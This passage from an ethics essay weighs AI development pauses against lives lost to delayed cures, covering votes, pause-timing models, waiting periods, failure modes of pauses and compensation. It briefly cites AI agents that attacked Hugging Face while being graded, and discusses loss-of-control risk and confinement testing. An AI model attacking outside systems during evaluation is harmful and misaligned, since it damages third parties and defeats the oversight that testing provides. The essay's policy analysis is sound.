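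Quarantine is a closer comparison. Suppose there is plague aboard a ship, and a passenger with no symptoms of plague will die unless she has an operation on shore. If officials keep her on board, she may die for the town's safety without having agreed to it. Most people would accept keeping her there if she were quite likely to start an epidemic, but not if the chance were one in a million. They would also want the officials to look for a safe way to get a surgeon to her.

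### Whether a vote could replace consent

Eight billion people will never all agree to the same risk, so perhaps a fair vote could stand in for their consent. Medicine has something like this for patients who can't speak for themselves. Since 1996, American rules have let researchers test emergency treatments on such patients, including people unconscious after a car crash, if they first consult the community and publicize their plans. In one trial of a blood substitute, people could opt out in advance by wearing a bracelet.

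The rules for emergency research allow doctors to enrol patients without consent only if the patient's life is already in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and the experimental treatment might help that patient. Bostrom might say that ageing puts everyone in this position. But a woman in Niger who can expect to live another 45 years is not facing an emergency, and she has time to wait for a safer treatment. She also couldn't opt out of a failed AI launch, as people can opt out of some emergency trials by wearing a bracelet.

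Voting has a further problem when people have different things to gain and lose. In a hospital ward where six patients are dying and four have broken legs, doctors could release a gas that would probably cure the six but might kill all ten. If the six outvote the four, the four still haven't consented, and it would be deeply wrong to treat them as if they had. If all ten were dying of the same disease and couldn't be treated separately, a vote would seem much fairer, because they would all have much the same to gain and lose.

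Patients who seek compassionate use are often dying, but most people are not. Fewer than one person in a hundred will die in the coming year, so in a vote on AI the healthy would outvote the dying whenever the two groups disagreed.

Even so, a vote would be better than leaving the decision to the companies. Griffith left the balance between access and safety to the elected branches for a similar reason, and Congress passed the law patients wanted 11 years later. But Congress represents only about 4% of the world's people, and it can't undo a launch that has killed everyone. It could end a mistaken slowdown, though too late for the patients who had already died.

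## Terms on which a slowdown could be justified to those it costs

Even if a patient can't reasonably reject every slowdown, she may be able to reject a particular one. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Richard Endörfer discusses an argument by Yunmeng Cai about risky but useful activities such as air travel. People who live under a flight path can't reasonably demand an end to flying, but they can reject a principle that lets airlines skip inspections, because a better principle would give passengers much the same benefit at less risk to the people below.

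The same reasoning should apply to caution. If two slowdowns would make the world equally safe and one would leave the patient better off, she can reject the other. Her loss depends on when the slowdown comes, what it covers, how long it lasts and what she gets in return.

### Before or after the system exists

Bostrom would pause between building superintelligence and releasing it, because he expects safety research to go fastest just after the system is built. Before then, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Afterward, they can run the system in confinement, look for ways it fails, raise its abilities gradually and use it to work on its own safety problems. If a month's delay harms a patient equally whenever it comes, it should come when researchers would learn the most.

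The economist Li Gan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Gan models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control. Both figures are judgments by the AI Futures Project, not measurements. Some of the danger comes from having a capable model in use, and this part grows with time. The rest comes from each step to a stronger model. Safety knowledge reduces both. The value of pausing for a month is then roughly

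value = m × A − w

where m is the safety knowledge researchers gain in a month, A is the danger still ahead and w is the danger of keeping the current model running for that month. At the start, A is 1.39 (the running total of danger that corresponds to a 75% chance of catastrophe), m is 0.086 and w is only 0.002, so a month's pause removes about 0.12 from the total. By month 16 the value is negative, because the current model is already dangerous and little danger remains ahead for new knowledge to reduce. A year's pause at the very start, with the freed computing power going to safety research, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%.

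Gan assumes that a month of safety research is equally productive at every stage and that its lessons still apply to later models. Bostrom expects researchers to learn much more from the finished system. When Gan changes the assumptions so that research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period, pausing at once is still best. If half of the early knowledge becomes useless by the end, the best time to start the pause moves to about month two, but the delay brings almost no gain. Waiting until about month nine is best only if both are true, and the risk then falls to 27% rather than 30%. So an early pause gets most of the benefit even on assumptions that favor Bostrom's view.

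They also disagree about when the danger occurs. In Bostrom's model, a finished system can't cause the catastrophe until someone releases it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were being graded at the time, which suggests that a system can do harm during testing. A pause spent studying superintelligence may therefore be more dangerous than Bostrom's model implies. Gan's main scenario assumes that the danger ends once the most capable system is complete. If the danger continues after that, late safety research becomes more valuable.

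An early pause may also mean a shorter delay for the patient, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and developers can partly catch up afterwards. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months. If a lab paused for a year, starting six weeks into the period, and then resumed at full effort, by Gan's formulas it would reach the final milestone less than six months late, and the risk would still fall to 20%. A year's pause just before the end would delay that milestone by nearly a year.

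Bostrom lists this sort of catching up among the ways a pause can backfire, since it might produce sudden advances that nobody is ready for. Gan assumes that a step to a stronger model is equally dangerous however quickly developers take it. If quicker steps are more dangerous, catching up gains the patient months but loses some of the safety that the slowdown provided.

### Keeping the clinic open

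Amodei's proposed waiting period applies only to work on later models, so a drug company could use the new model from the first day. Similarly, Gan's pause for safety research takes computing power from developing stronger models and leaves customers' share unchanged.

Gan also works out the cheapest plan, within one class of policies, that keeps the monthly danger below a fixed limit while delaying no milestone by more than a year. Under this plan, the lab would spend its first seven and a half months entirely on safety research and serve no customers. Customers would lose 4.1% of the value of the lab's services over five years but about 50% over the first two, so a patient with two years to live would bear the larger loss.

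Protecting today's tools would do little to speed up cures that need stronger AI. Take the earlier example of a cure that is 50 years away with ordinary research, but which much stronger AI would bring within five. A year without any AI would delay it by 0.9 years. If exempt medical tools doubled the pace of research during that year, the delay would be 0.8 years, and if they made research five times as fast, it would be 0.5 years. Today's assistants, which may speed up research by about a fifth, would barely shorten the delay. The value of a medical exemption therefore depends on the tools it covers, and a slowdown is meant to delay the general systems that Amodei expects to transform medicine.

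During a slowdown, a very capable system could still work on medicine inside a secure laboratory. Bostrom mentions specialized uses that wouldn't require full release, but he doubts that death rates would fall quickly, because trials take a long time.

The exemption could also become a loophole. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exception for national security might push AI development into the military. A medical exception could tempt a company to describe its next general-purpose model as a medical research tool. Exempting medical uses of models that have already passed their safety tests would be safer than exempting the training of new ones, although it would help patients less.

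### Two weeks or twenty years

Amodei's proposed law has five elements: a waiting period, risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and broader limits on the pace of development. The waiting period would initially be 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's voluntary 14-day version, if the company applied it to every new model, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

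The table uses Lifland's estimates for white-collar work and the earlier range of 250,000 to 36 million deaths per year of delay. It assumes that medical progress is delayed proportionally. The last column shows how much the risk of catastrophe would have to fall, on the high estimate, for the delay to save as many people now alive as would die because of it.

| Slowdown | Delay to AI | Lives lost to delay | Cut in risk needed |
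|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day waits | 4 weeks | 19,000 to 2.8 million | 0.03 points |
| 60-to-90-day waits | 3.5 to 5 months | 73,000 to 15 million | 0.18 points |
| One-year pause | 1 year | 250,000 to 36 million | 0.44 points |
| Twenty-year ban | 20 years | 5 million to 720 million | 8.8 points |

A mild measure is much easier to justify to the patient than a ban. For someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, a twenty-year ban would have to remove nearly all of that risk to break even on the high estimate, while the 14-day waits would have to remove only 1/300 of it.

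Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, doubts that waiting 14 days per generation of models would achieve much. He calculates that if six more generations separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, the waits would give everyone 84 more days to live. He compares this to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer waits unless competitors do the same.

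If Häggström is right, the 14-day waits are bad for the patient too, since she could lose her cure to a delay that only postpones the catastrophe. Amodei would answer that the odds of catastrophe aren't fixed, because developers can make AI safer by how they build it. That is a good reason to wait only if they use the two weeks to test the new model and act on the results.

### How a pause can fail

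Many of the other dangers on Bostrom's list would also leave the patient worse off without making anyone safer. A pause might come so early that people decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. It might produce paperwork that slows useful products without reducing the real risks. Developers might move to less careful countries or work in secret, and governments that had signed an agreement might cheat or accuse each other of cheating. A recession could make people more hostile to one another, and the institutions set up to enforce a ban could make governments more authoritarian. During the pause, the world would also remain exposed to dangers that better AI might have reduced.

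These dangers depend on who does the pausing. A company ahead of its rivals can use some of its lead to take extra precautions. This needs no new bureaucracy and ends by itself when a rival catches up. Bostrom likes this kind of pause best, but these leads last only a few months. A government moratorium can last longer, and he thinks it is more likely to continue after it has served its purpose if it comes from a popular movement against AI than from a technical judgment. An international ban with good inspections would leave developers nowhere else to go, so nobody would be left to restart development if the ban went on too long.

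This is awkward for anyone who agrees with Lifland that making superintelligence safe will take many years, because a pause long enough to help would be harder to end than a short one. Bostrom suggests a limited compromise in which the United States and China suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centers are idle.

### Whether anyone would start again

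The researcher Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks people worry far too much about a permanent halt. She argues that if AI is as useful as its supporters say, nobody is likely to forget about it. She compares the worry to a person on fire not wanting the flames put out for fear of never getting warm again. She admits that she may be missing something.

In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, the pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues that AI has advanced so fast because of heavy investment, and that investors may not return once they lose confidence. A pause would then probably turn into an "AI winter", a long period with little funding or progress. Wolajacy thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

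Both views have precedents. Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, and recovered each time. But after 1978 American utilities ordered almost no nuclear reactors for about thirty years, though federal law never forbade it. On wolajacy's own account, chips would keep improving during an AI winter, so the same systems should eventually become much cheaper to build. That makes a delay of decades more plausible than a permanent halt, but a thirty-year delay would still be a serious loss for someone with 40 years left to live.

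The patient with two years left has no stake in this dispute, because she would lose as much from a five-year halt as from a permanent one. But if a slowdown continues with no clear end, the young and healthy will have complaints against it too.

Bostrom describes two ways a launch could be postponed endlessly. The people in charge might intend to launch but put it off each time the date arrives. Or they might consistently prefer to wait, because people with power over a launch will usually be neither very old nor very sick, and by the time waiting no longer suits them, younger people may have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he is more worried about an international body with wide discretion. Giving seriously ill people seats on that body would be a partial remedy.

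An end date is the simplest safeguard. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a leading company stop work on stronger models and resume if the others don't follow. In the meantime, its staff would move to safety research and products rather than lose their jobs. This also partly answers wolajacy's objection, since a company that keeps its staff and customers can restart more easily.

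A fixed date can arrive while the system is still dangerous, so Bostrom also models a policy of launching early if safety tests go well and waiting if they go badly. In his model, a system's chance of failing each test equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. If that risk stayed the same, a system with a 10% risk would pass three tests in a row 73% of the time, one with a 20% risk 51% of the time, and one with an 80% risk less than 1% of the time. Such tests would expose a very dangerous system but do little to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

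Passing a few tests shouldn't automatically end a slowdown, but the patient could reasonably reject one that no test result could end. A government could meet her objection by letting the restrictions lapse on a set date unless it publishes evidence that the danger remains and that more time would reduce it.

### Fifty cents in advance

The patient may still die because of a slowdown, however good its terms. Endörfer mainly asks what we owe people harmed by something that was justified. He imagines Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and who loses an arm to debris from a passing plane. Ten million people live under flight paths, and each has a one in a million chance of such an injury. If $500,000 would fully compensate for the injury, the people who benefit from flying could either pay that sum to anyone who is hurt, or pay everyone under the flight paths 50 cents in advance and nothing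 afterwards.

The two offers are worth the same on average beforehand. A contractualist who judges only ex ante therefore can't explain why Jeb should get more than his 50 cents, and Endörfer finds it callous to tell Jeb that the matter is settled. Endörfer doesn't think a general duty to help people in trouble solves the problem. If that duty only requires getting Jeb to a hospital, the response is still callous. If it requires fully restoring what he lost, flying would be acceptable on the ex post view too, and the ex ante view would lose its main advantage of forbidding less.

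If we owe Jeb something for a justified risk, it is hard to see why we would owe the patient nothing for justified caution. She bears her loss for everyone's safety, much as Jeb bears his for other people's travel. The plane injured Jeb whereas the slowdown only left the patient ill, but a legal ban stops other people from trying to save her.

The practical difference is larger, because Jeb can use the money afterwards, but the patient will be dead, and nobody may ever know whether AI would have saved her. Paying her in advance is the only option left, so it is less callous than paying Jeb in advance. The payment could also be far more than 50 cents. With a 20% chance of a cure, a 60-day wait shortens her expected life by about six months. If a year of life is worth six times a person's yearly consumption, as American surveys suggest, she should get about three years' worth of spending. With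 a 5% chance, she should get about nine months' worth. Funding ordinary research and faster trials would come closer than either payment to giving her what she wants, and by lowering death rates it would also reduce the harm of waiting for everyone else.

Poor people would be much easier to compensate for a delay, because many of them are dying of things that doctors can already prevent. At about $4,000 a life, saving as many people as would die because of a year's delay would cost $1 billion on the low estimate and $144 billion on the high one, or roughly $100 for each person in the rich countries. Endörfer makes a similar point about Jeb, that when very many people share the cost of compensation, no one pays enough to have a strong complaint. The high figure is unrealistic, because malaria kills about 600,000 people a year and bednets can't save 36 million, so most of the money would have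 to go to more expensive treatments.

Someone who adds up lives could count this spending as making up for the lives lost to a slowdown, but a contractualist couldn't, because a bed net for a child in Niger does nothing for a woman with pancreatic cancer in Ohio. For the child, though, the net might be full compensation in the sense Endörfer borrows from the philosopher Robert Nozick, leaving her no worse off than she would have been without the slowdown. She might lose a small chance of a future cure but gain a larger chance of surviving this year.

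The money has to be extra, though. Rich countries could buy the nets without slowing AI, and they probably ought to. If a government slows AI and pays only for the nets it would have bought anyway, the child still benefits from the added safety, as everyone does, but nobody has compensated her for the delay.
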